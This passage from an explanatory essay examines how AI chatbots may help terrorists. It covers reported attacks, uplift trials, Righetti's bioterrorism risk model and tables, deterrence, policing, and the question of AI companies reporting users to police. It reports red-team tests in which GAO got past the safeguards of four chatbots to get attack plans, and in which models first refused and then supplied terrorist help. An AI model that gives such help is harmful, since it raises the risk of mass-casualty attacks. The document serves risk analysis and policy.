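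This table probably makes attackers who use AI look more suicidal than they are, because it contains some of the best-known and most destructive attacks. In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and survived to face the courts. According to the Irish Examiner, he had allegedly used a chatbot to help write a manifesto and a plan. Plotters whom the police arrest before they attack are also usually still alive. ICCT describes the case of a teenager who will face the courts after Canadian police made an arrest in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

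The attackers in Palm Springs and Delhi used AI chatbots but still relied on accomplices. The chatbots answered questions, while people supplied chemicals, vehicles, company and encouragement. As long as an attack needs such things, it will often involve someone who expects to survive it.

But none of the alleged helpers went to the police in time. In RISE, two alarmed recruits informed on the plot within weeks. Park shared Bartkus's beliefs and the Delhi group shared a cause, so they had less reason to be alarmed.

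### The argument that AI has changed terrorism little

Sceptical terrorism researchers accept that extremists use generative AI, and expect them to use it more, but deny that it has transformed what terrorists can do. They argue that chatbots speed up tasks such as writing propaganda or researching a target, which terrorists could already do with search engines, online maps and drones. There is little evidence so far that anyone has used a chatbot to find a new method of attack.

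Their argument rests partly on history. Terrorists tend to choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that a small Swiss timer, made to remind drivers when their parking would run out, worked very well in bombs. More recently, terrorists have turned to knives and vehicles. Al-Qaida spent considerable resources on chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has never shown a serious ability to use them. Officials warned for years about devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, but by the spring of 2026 nobody could confidently attribute one to a terrorist organisation.

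Sceptics add that false alarms do harm. They divert money and attention from real attacks, and fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Sceptics also think AI has drawbacks for terrorists. Chatbots still make things up, which is dangerous for someone mixing explosives, and records of the chats can give the police a warning or evidence.

The four attacks fit this argument fairly well. The attackers used guns, vehicles and homemade explosives, all of which terrorists had used for decades. None used a biological weapon or anything else that could have killed on the scale of an epidemic. Livelsberger had military training, Van Rootselaar had handled guns for years, Bartkus had a partner and Nabi had an organisation. It would be difficult to prove that any of these attacks depended on a chatbot.

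Proving that the chatbots made no difference would be just as hard. An attacker who can get patient help at any hour may keep going when he would otherwise have given up. Even a chatbot that only saves time makes an attack easier to attempt, especially for isolated people who have nobody else to ask.

The evidence about groups is also mixed. Some specialists doubt that jihadist organisations have much operational need for generative AI. But ICCT describes Cambridge University research in which militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told interviewers that they used chatbots to make explosive devices more powerful and improve their tactics. "They use it a lot", according to the interviews. The militants may have exaggerated, but they had no obvious reason to invent this. Sceptics say terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools, which is a reason to expect them to like chatbots, since chatbots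 are both.

The sceptics are most convincing about attacks that have already happened, but those attacks are a weaker guide to catastrophic misuse, for two reasons. First, most terrorist organisations want publicity or concessions, and a knife or a truck is good enough for that. Somebody who wants to kill most of humanity could not do it with any cheap and familiar weapon. He would have to try something difficult, so expert help would be worth far more to him than to an ordinary terrorist. Second, the attackers of 2025 used the models of 2025, and later models can do considerably more. Researchers have tried to measure directly what chatbots will provide and how much it helps.

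Court files and company records, like the databases of attackers, mostly leave out people who gave up. One person may have dropped the idea of a massacre after a chatbot refused to help, and another may have stopped because he worried that the company was reading his messages and that he would be arrested. The police would have had no reason to look at either person's account.

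## Trials, models and forecasts of how AI changes the risk

The larger worry is that chatbots will let attackers use weapons far deadlier than guns and homemade explosives. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why he fears this and why it might not happen.

### Ability and motive

Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. In Amodei's account, anyone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career. Such a person has a lot to lose and is unlikely to want to kill strangers for no benefit. A disturbed loner may want to kill and can attack a school with a gun, but he can't make a virus. Amodei suspects that the people most able to cause mass death are less likely than others to want it.

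An AI system could guide an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. A loner would then have a virologist's ability without the career that gives the virologist a reason to hold back. In the economic model, many of these newly capable people would lose less from punishment than the experts would.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's view. He replies that when an attack takes a lot of ability, the people who succeed will be able, whatever the correlation between ability and the desire to attack. In an invented example, 1 in 10,000 trained biologists wants to start an epidemic, compared with 1 in 2,000 other people, and there are 10,000 biologists and a million others. If only biologists can start an epidemic, there is one capable attacker, who is a biologist. If AI gives everyone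 the ability, there are 501, and 500 of them have no training in biology.

Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attackers more than lack of motivation, because wanting to cause mass harm takes no special knowledge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* is more reassuring, noting that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

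Like the databases of attackers, that fact can't show how much deterrence contributes. Perhaps hardly any biologists want to kill large numbers of people, or a few are tempted but fear losing their freedom and careers. That fear would not carry over to people without a good career.

### Would disturbed attackers bother?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely heard, is that a model may be useful in principle for making a weapon, but the people who would gain most from it may never use it that way. The work would take months even with an AI guide, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. They may also dislike the method, because a virus could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have.

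Murderers also seem to copy one another's methods. Amodei observes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no new technology explains the change. This tendency to copy is some comfort while no famous attacker has used a virus, but one notorious case could lead others to try it.

Amodei calls all this "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers are often willing to prepare for a long time. As in Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual, the motive has to appear only once. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack across millions of people and several years.

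### Laboratory trials

Amodei's argument depends on AI being able to make an untrained person competent in a laboratory. An uplift trial tests this by giving the same tasks to people with and without an AI system. Transformer reports on a trial that the non-profit Active Site published in early 2026, in which 153 novices attempted five biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use a leading AI model from mid-2025, and others had the internet but no AI. Only 5 to 7 percent of either group completed the three core tasks, and AI made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

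This trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weaker evidence against a smaller effect. If the two groups were about the same size, only four or five people in each completed the core tasks. A trial that small would probably miss an increase in the true success rate from 5 to 10 percent. That increase could matter a great deal if millions of people had the same help.

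Other measurements from the same period looked more worrying. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio wrote a test of the practical problems virologists face in the lab, and in the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. These results can be consistent with Active Site's, because a novice may get an excellent answer about a failed experiment and still handle the equipment badly. Help with one stage is also of little use to someone who gets stuck at the next.

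Google and Anthropic have also asked experts to test how much their models would help with biological threats. According to Transformer, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. If they are right, AI will first help people who already have skills, many of whom have careers to lose.

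That may not last, because the models in Active Site's trial are now well over a year old and the newest ones are much more capable. By January 2026, Amodei believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone through the whole process who had a science degree, but not one in biology.

### Tests of chatbots' answers

Other researchers have tested whether chatbots will help with an attack at all. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested four of the most widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced feasible plans for conventional attacks, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, but GAO got past them. The chatbots provided no new information, but they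 saved time, since GAO thought that assembling such plans would otherwise take weeks or months.

Tech Against Terrorism ran a broader test in 2026, sending 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses. About a third of the answers (32 percent, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and 57 percent were complete refusals. In 15 percent of cases, the model began by refusing and then supplied the material.

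CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026) reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a test by the same organisation. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. A Turkish report on the same research, Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, explains that the three in five were models whose safeguards somebody had removed, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary chatbots. A model from Meta scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. Meta had released it for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model released that way.

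Laboratory trials and chatbot tests measure ability, not intent. GAO's staff and Active Site's novices did not intend to harm anyone and had no reason to fear the police. Such tests can help estimate how many people could carry out an attack with AI, but not how many would want to, or how many of those the threat of prison would deter.

### From ability to an epidemic

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) combines measures of ability with an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. His model covers attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes and releases a known virus without direction from a larger organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people.

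The model multiplies six quantities:

1. The number of people who have the money for equipment, divided by education.
2. The share who could make the virus under good laboratory conditions.
3. The share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials, avoid the police and release the virus.
4. The share who would try in a given year, meaning that they put in at least a month of effort.
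5. The chance that a release grows into an epidemic. The virus might not spread among people, or health officials might contain it.
6. The number of people an epidemic would kill.

The table below uses the central values from Righetti's summary for a world without further help from AI. The summary labels the third quantity the share "caught or stopped", but Righetti uses it as the share who succeed. The two calculated rows come from multiplying his figures.

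| | People with biology doctorates | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would also succeed in the real world | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people (calculated) | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
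| Expected attacks per year (calculated) | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

The last row adds up to 0.0087 attacks a year, or roughly a 0.9 percent annual chance of an attack. Righetti thinks about one attack in five would become an epidemic, which makes the chance of an epidemic about 0.17 percent a year. His own figures, 1 percent and 0.15 percent, differ slightly because he ran the model 100,000 times with varying inputs, and because some of his detailed estimates for people without doctorates are lower than those in the summary.

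An average epidemic of this kind would kill about 2.5 million people, an estimate based mainly on natural epidemics. Righetti's central estimate is about 2,000 deaths a year, averaged over many possible years. Nearly all of those years would have no deaths from such an attack, but a very rare one could have millions.

Some of these inputs are much better supported by evidence than others. Governments publish figures on university degrees, and historians have studied many natural epidemics. But experts disagree about how hard it is to make a virus. Some told Righetti that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses.

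Experts generally thought that the practical obstacles outside the laboratory were easier to overcome, though many lone terrorists are incompetent and some reveal their plans. Righetti cites research which found that American terrorists acting alone were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for members of groups. The lone actors may have done little that was illegal for much of that time, but the figure suggests that a careful one could have years to work before the police reach him.

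Righetti also estimated how long would-be attackers would persist, which bears on Amodei's point about patience. He looked at past plots and expert opinion and, as a rough check, at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Of the people who spend a month working on an attack, he estimates that about 32 percent would still be working on it after three months, 16 percent after six months and 8 percent after a year.

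Would-be attackers' impatience therefore protects people now, but AI could weaken this protection by speeding up the work. If AI let a novice do in three months what now takes a year, about four times as many would-be attackers would persist long enough to do it.

### The same model with help from AI

Righetti then supposes that future AI passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a flu virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, science graduates with AI produce attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory, with an average score of 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The AI models in Active Site's trial fell well short of the improvement supposed in the first test, although the tasks were different.

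The scenario includes no new safeguards. Righetti leaves the numbers of people and the real-world success rates as they were, and changes the following:

| | People with biology doctorates | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people (calculated) | 40,200 | 726,000 | 660,000 |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
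| Expected attacks per year (calculated) | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

Multiplying these values gives about 0.069 attacks a year and a 1.4 percent annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti's simulations give 1.05 percent, about seven times his estimate without AI. With AI, his central estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

In these tables, further help from AI changes who is expected to attack as well as the number of expected attacks. People with biology doctorates account for about 70 percent of expected attacks without that help and about 18 percent with it, even though their own expected number of attacks doubles. Most of the expected attacks then come from people without such doctorates, whose training and careers may give them less reason to fear a prison sentence.

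Righetti assumes that people without doctorates would attempt attacks twice as often, because more of them might try if they knew that AI made success more likely. This is a loss of deterrence by denial. Without the doubling, the calculated chance of an epidemic would be about 0.8 percent instead of 1.4 percent, so this assumption accounts for a good part of the increase.

Amodei thinks that able people are less likely to want mass death, while Righetti assigns biologists a rate of attempts ten times that of other science graduates, because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. Both could be right, because people who want to cause mass death don't always try. An untrained person may badly want to start an epidemic but never begin because he knows he can't.

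If that is common, AI could raise the rate of attempts by much more than a factor of two. If everyone in the AI scenario tried as often as Righetti thinks biologists do, at 0.3 per million a year, the chance of an epidemic would be about 8 percent a year. There is no strong reason to expect exactly that rate, but the example shows that the risk depends heavily on how often people try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

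### Where deterrence fits into the model

Righetti's model has no separate step for punishment. Fear of punishment can only lower the rate at which people try, while the police can lower the real-world success rate through disruption, by catching people before they finish.

Nobody has good records of people trying to start epidemics, so Righetti used other kinds of behaviour, which statisticians call reference classes, to estimate how often this happens.

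| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Known attempts to obtain unconventional weapons | About 0.01, for science graduates | A rough guide |
| Americans' attempts to assassinate a US president | About 0.1 | A rough guide |
| People with relevant extreme beliefs, and how often extremists act violently | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Probably too low |
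| Survey of experts and forecasters | 1 to 100 for biologists, 0.01 to 100 for science graduates | Probably too high |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five million, but they concern different groups of people. Even for biologists alone, Righetti's estimates range from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. He also considered mass shooters, serial killers and suicidal pilots, and guessed that attempts to start an epidemic were at least ten times rarer than any of their crimes.

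Most of these comparisons start from people who acted despite the threat of punishment, so the numbers already reflect the effect of existing laws, and nobody knows how large that effect is. A rate of 0.03 per million could mean that 0.03 people per million want to attack and punishment stops none of them, or that 0.3 want to and punishment stops nine in ten. Both cases carry the same risk today, but the second would become much worse if AI made people with less fear of prison able to attack.

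Suppose that one capable person in a million would attack each year if nobody feared punishment, and that punishment stops nine in ten of these would-be attackers. Suppose also that AI increases the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, as in Righetti's simulations.

| Capable people | Expected attacks with no punishment | Expected attacks if punishment stops nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
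| 89,000 | One every 11 years | One every 112 years |
| 981,000 | About one a year | One every 10 years |

Punishment prevents more attacks in the second row than in the first, but people are still less safe in the second. Attacks are slightly more frequent with both AI and punishment than with neither. Punishment would have to stop about 109 of every 110 would-be attackers, instead of 99, to return the rate to one attack in 112 years.

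Harsher sentences are unlikely to achieve that if the remaining attackers expect to die or value mass death above anything a court could take from them. The newly capable people might also be harder to deter than the experts were. If punishment deterred only half the would-be attackers among them, an attack would occur about every two years.

This example probably exaggerates the increase in one respect, because it assumes that the newly capable people want to attack as often as the experts do. Righetti expects them to try less often, so in his model an elevenfold increase in capable people raises the risk of an epidemic only sevenfold.

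### What experts and forecasters think

Righetti drew on a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI-enabled biological risk, which covered questions closely related to each step of his model. The respondents were 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Their median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making a flu virus was 0.8 percent after three months of effort and 7 percent after a year. They split between confidence that a suitable virus already exists and confidence that it does not, partly because they read the question differently.

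The answers about motive were much higher than Righetti's. He suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, and recent history supports his suspicion. If 100 in every million capable biologists tried each year, the 20,100 capable biologists in his summary would make about two attacks a year, and one in five attacks would start an epidemic. Attacks don't seem to be happening at anything like that rate. But history is weak evidence for or against the lower estimates. If the chance of an attack were 0.9 percent a year, there would still be about a three in four chance of seeing none in 30 years.

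Righetti then asked six other experts and five superforecasters to review his model. He deliberately included experts with different published views. The table gives middle estimates, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| | Righetti | The six experts | All eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic without further AI help | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
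| Annual chance with AI help | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year with AI help | 14,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because all eleven had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Their individual estimates also varied widely, and in several cases two people's ranges did not overlap. Still, the medians suggest that people who had thought about the question for several hours expected AI with these abilities to multiply the risk by three to six.

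### Reasons to think the estimates too high or too low

Terrorists have never succeeded in starting an epidemic. Al-Qaida and the Islamic State mostly had their scientists work on weapons that do not spread from person to person, and the Covid-19 pandemic does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. If something else stops them, AI that supplies knowledge will change the risk less than Righetti's model predicts.

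The estimates may also be too low. Righetti regards his figure as closer to a minimum for the biological danger from AI, because it leaves out larger terrorist groups, governments and weapons such as anthrax. It also assumes that the attacker copies a known virus. When he adds AI that can help discover a more dangerous virus, the annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

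Ability and motive could also rise together. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their attempt rate to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Both changes together raise expected deaths above 100,000. An AI company that measures only the change in success rate could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

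Better trials could settle much of the argument about laboratory skill, but Righetti expects it to remain harder to estimate how often people attempt an attack. Public records of attempts are incomplete. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. Governments may know more because they hold secret records of such cases.

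## What police and courts can do before an attack

In Righetti's model, the police reduce the risk by catching people before they can attack. An arrest stops someone who expects to die as surely as it stops anyone else, so this protection works even against people who don't fear punishment. But the police must find the plotter in time and have legal grounds to act against somebody who has not hurt anyone yet.

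### Legal grounds for acting early

Ordinary criminal law applies only late in the preparation of an attack. In England, an attempted crime requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", so a man who has bought chemicals and chosen a target may not yet be guilty of an attempt. Legislators have therefore created several ways for police and courts to intervene sooner.

| Tool | Example | When the authorities can act |
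|---|---|---|
| Preparatory offence | Terrorism Act 2006, section 5 (United Kingdom) | Police can arrest once they suspect that someone who intends terrorism has done anything to prepare for it |
| Preparatory offence | US Code, title 18, section 175 | Police can arrest someone for having, or trying to get, a biological agent for use as a weapon |
| Undercover operation | Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, section 29 (United Kingdom) | An informant or undercover officer can start before any attack, but an arrest still requires a suspected offence |
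| Restrictions on grounds of danger | Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (United Kingdom) | The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the person has been involved in terrorism; police can arrest him if he breaks the conditions |
| Preventive detention | Criminal Code, division 105 (Australia) | Police can detain a suspect if a terrorist attack could happen within 14 days |
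| Removal of weapons | Gun violence restraining orders, Penal Code (California) | A judge must find a significant danger that the person will hurt himself or others with a gun; no crime is necessary |

Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 applies very early in a plot. It covers any conduct in preparation for terrorism, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and doesn't require prosecutors to identify a target. But they must prove that the defendant intended to commit terrorism or help someone else commit it, and British law limits terrorism to acts done for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

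The American biological weapons statute doesn't require prosecutors to prove that a defendant acted for a cause. They don't always have to prove that anyone planned an attack either, because the statute allows up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. Japanese police had no comparable law to use against Aum for possessing sarin.

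The British restrictions are for people the security services consider dangerous but prosecutors can't charge, perhaps because the evidence is secret. They can include an electronic tag, a fixed place to sleep, and limits on travel, computers and contacts. Usually only a handful of people are under them at once. Australia's emergency detention power lets police hold someone for 48 hours under federal law, or up to 14 days under state laws. That would do little to stop someone who needs another year to finish a pathogen, but section 175 would already apply to him.

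The murders in Southport, England, exposed a gap in British law. In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a dance class and seriously injured ten other people (Brahde, 2026, *Violent video watched by Southport killer still on X*). He had made the poison ricin and kept a terrorist training manual, but investigators found no ideological cause, so section 5 did not cover his plan. In March 2025 Jonathan Hall, the reviewer of terrorism laws, proposed a new offence of preparing to kill two or more people for any reason, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The home secretary at the time promised to legislate.

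A new offence might not have saved the girls, though, because the police already had grounds to arrest Rudakubana. In March 2022 officers found him on a bus with a knife and took him home, even though he told them he wanted to stab somebody. A central question for the Southport Inquiry was how someone with "clear indicators of serious risk" could do so much harm. It found "catastrophic" failures by several agencies, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies*.

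### How police find out about plots

Police discover most of the plots they stop through routine work or tips from the public. *Building on Clues* (Strom et al., 2010) examined 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68. In more than 80 percent of the foiled plots, police officers or members of the public noticed the first clue. Erik Dahl's *The Plots That Failed* (2011), which covers 176 unsuccessful plots over 25 years, also stresses informants, tips and ordinary police work.

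Mass surveillance seems to have contributed much less. In 2014 the think tank New America reviewed the cases of 225 people in the United States whom it linked to al-Qaida or similar groups. The government's bulk collection of telephone records had identifiably helped start at most 1.8 percent of these cases, and its surveillance of foreigners' communications 4.4 percent. However, New America could not determine what had started many of the other cases, and agencies have reasons to hide their methods.

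The pattern is similar for mass shootings. RAND's *Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* (2022), which draws on more than 600 completed and foiled plots, reports that tips from the public exposed most of the foiled ones. In a 2021 study of 67 averted attacks on American schools, the US Secret Service found that friends and classmates were most likely to have seen or heard about the plan.

Police also sometimes discover plots by luck. In 2005 a man robbing petrol stations around Los Angeles dropped his mobile phone, which led police to a small group that was using the robberies to pay for planned attacks on synagogues and military sites.

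These studies show how much the police rely on other people. A lone actor gives them fewer chances and leaks his intentions less often than other attackers. The studies don't show what share of all plots the police stop, because researchers can't count plots that nobody noticed and the plotters abandoned, and some of the foiled plots would have failed anyway.

The police may also have less time than they used to. *Youth involved in nearly half of terrorism probes*, by Trindade Pereira, reports a finding by the Institute for Economics and Peace that radicalisation can now take weeks or days, where it once took months or years. Minors and young adults accounted for 42 percent of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025. The youth of these suspects may help the police, since teenagers have parents, teachers and classmates who might notice something.

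### Undercover cases and people who would never have acted

Informants are also the most controversial of these sources. In a typical American sting, an informant or undercover agent offers a suspect a fake bomb, and the FBI arrests the suspect when he tries to use it. In *Illusion of Justice* (2014), Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School reported that nearly half of more than 500 federal terrorism convictions came from cases involving informants. They argued that the FBI had created some of the plots it stopped.

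The best-known example is the Newburgh Four. An FBI informant who posed as a wealthy terrorist offered James Cromitie, a poor man from Newburgh, New York, as much as $250,000. In 2009 Cromitie and three recruits planted fake bombs outside synagogues in the Bronx. Each received 25 years in prison. In 2023 the judge who had sentenced them ordered three of the men released and called the United States the real lead conspirator.

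American courts reject an entrapment defence if the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. That test is hard to apply to someone who talks about violence but has never acted on it. A sting can prove that he would set off a bomb if someone else did all the work, but not that he would ever have obtained one on his own. Counting every sting arrest as a prevented attack therefore exaggerates what the police achieve.

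AI weakens this objection somewhat. If a man lacks only the knowledge to make a weapon, a chatbot could give him the help he would otherwise have got from an informant. The objection is still strong where the informant supplied the motive, for example by offering money.

Stings may also protect people without leading to an arrest. A plotter who knows about them has to wonder whether any stranger who offers help works for the police. If that makes him give up looking for a chemist, he may never get any further. An AI system would let him seek help without involving a stranger.

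### Evidence on removing weapons

Many American states let judges order guns taken from people in crisis. In California, relatives, police, employers and teachers can ask for such an order. An emergency order lasts 21 days, and after a hearing a judge can extend it for up to five years.

People use these orders to respond to threats of mass violence. April Zeoli and colleagues (2022) examined 6,787 cases in six states and found that 662, about 10 percent, involved a threat to kill at least three people. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 cases in California in which someone had threatened or seemed to be planning a mass shooting. None of the shootings had happened by the time of the study. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and most people who make such threats never carry them out.

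The evidence on suicide is better. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2024) studied 4,583 people under these orders in four states and estimated that the orders prevented about one suicide for every 17 issued. They counted the suicides in this group and estimated how many more people in it would have died if they had kept their guns. The estimate depends on how many of them would have used a gun, but the reasoning is sound, because suicide attempts with guns are far more likely to be fatal than attempts by most other methods. Since many mass shooters intend to die, the same orders could plausibly prevent some shootings too.

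A court order barring one person from having guns may do little if someone else in the house owns them. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had returned seized guns to their lawful owner. Such orders also have no obvious equivalent for AI. A company can close an account, but the user can open another or switch to a different model.

### Helpers and suppliers who want to live

The threat of punishment can still reduce the danger from an attacker who does not fear it, because it can deter people whose help he needs. Accomplices to a murder can face the same sentence as the murderer. In Britain, section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 requires anyone who knows or believes they have information that could help prevent an act of terrorism to tell the police. The duty covers friends and relatives, but it applies only to terrorism. BBC News reported that the Southport Inquiry blamed the parents of the attacker,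 Rudakubana, for failing in a "moral duty" to report him.

American prosecutors have gone further with parents. In 2024 a Michigan court sentenced both parents of a school shooter to at least ten years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. They had given him access to a gun and ignored signs that he was dangerous. Such sentences give parents a reason to lock up their guns. But they could also make a parent who has already been careless afraid to call the police, much as David Kaczynski feared what the courts would do to his brother.

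Chemical suppliers have businesses to protect, which gives them a reason to report suspicious buyers. A 2019 European Union regulation requires companies that sell certain chemicals useful for explosives to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. In the United States in 2011, a chemical supplier told the FBI about an odd order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who was building a bomb. He had no accomplice who could betray him, but he still had to buy materials. He received a life sentence.

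It is hard to know how much of this help comes from fear of punishment. A chemical company may report a strange order because the law requires it, because a bombing would ruin its reputation, or because its staff don't want anyone to die. With a legal duty to report, an unsure clerk at least knows whom to call, and a careless competitor has a harder time winning customers by asking no questions.

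### When AI replaces an accomplice

A plot becomes more exposed with each person it needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that each helper independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing or informing the police, that heavier penalties for helpers could raise that chance to 50 percent, and that one refusal is enough to end the plot.

| Human helpers needed | Chance that the plot ends, with present penalties | Chance that the plot ends, with heavier penalties |
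|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 88% |
| 2 | 51% | 75% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

If AI replaces two of the three helpers, the plot is more likely to continue under the heavier penalties than it was with all three helpers under the lighter ones. If AI replaces all three, penalties for helpers have no effect. A refusal would not always end a real plot, because the attacker might find someone else, but each new person he approached would also learn of his plan.

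The Palm Springs and Delhi attacks suggest that AI has so far replaced the people who advise attackers more than the people who supply them. Laws that apply to sellers of chemicals, DNA and laboratory equipment should therefore remain effective for longer than attackers' fear that a knowledgeable friend will report them.

A company that runs a commercial chatbot can also check users' conversations, which it can't do when someone consults a human adviser. If the company notices a plan and tells the police, it may expose an attacker who has avoided all human accomplices. Governments have begun to ask when companies should make such reports.

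### When AI companies should call the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers might refer a user to the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. This policy is understandable, since an unexpected police visit can make a crisis worse, but it could miss suicidal attackers who reveal only that they want to die.

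The company had begun revising its criteria some months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. O'Leary told the Canadian government afterwards that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. But even the looser criteria in her letter concern "imminent violence", which doesn't obviously include somebody a year away from finishing a biological weapon.

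Canada's main response is *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced in June 2026. Under the bill, a chatbot service would have to break off a conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people if the user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Companies would have to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying the police, and how often they have done so. The bill's chatbot provisions do not require them to notify the police, although the government could add further measures for such emergencies by regulation.

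A crisis service could help a person in despair whose mood might pass. It would probably do little to stop a careful planner, who wouldn't reveal his intentions, or an apocalyptic believer, who wouldn't think he was in crisis.

MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December, with amendments due in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, but the federal justice minister's office replied that the code already applies to them, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Robert Diab, a law professor, agreed that existing offences and the new bill would be enough, and he expects the bill to make it easier to bring such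 cases to court.

The province is also suing OpenAI in California. Its attorney general says the company refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), the case depends on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company. Since the 1970s, California's courts have required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, but a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the danger.

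A public hearing in Britain in November 2026 discussed the Tumbler Ridge case and OpenAI's failure to alert the police, Novinky.cz reports. The Southport Inquiry was taking evidence from technology companies that month. Its second phase covers people fixated on violence, the influence of the internet and whether current laws work, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 2 Begins* (2026). The inquiry aims to report by May 2027, so any resulting British duty is probably some way off.

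Reporting laws in the European Union and California only partly cover dangerous users of AI. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unclear how far this applies to private chats with an AI system. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report some safety incidents within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. That law mainly covers failures such as a stolen or uncontrollable model, not customers planning murder.

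### The arithmetic of screening

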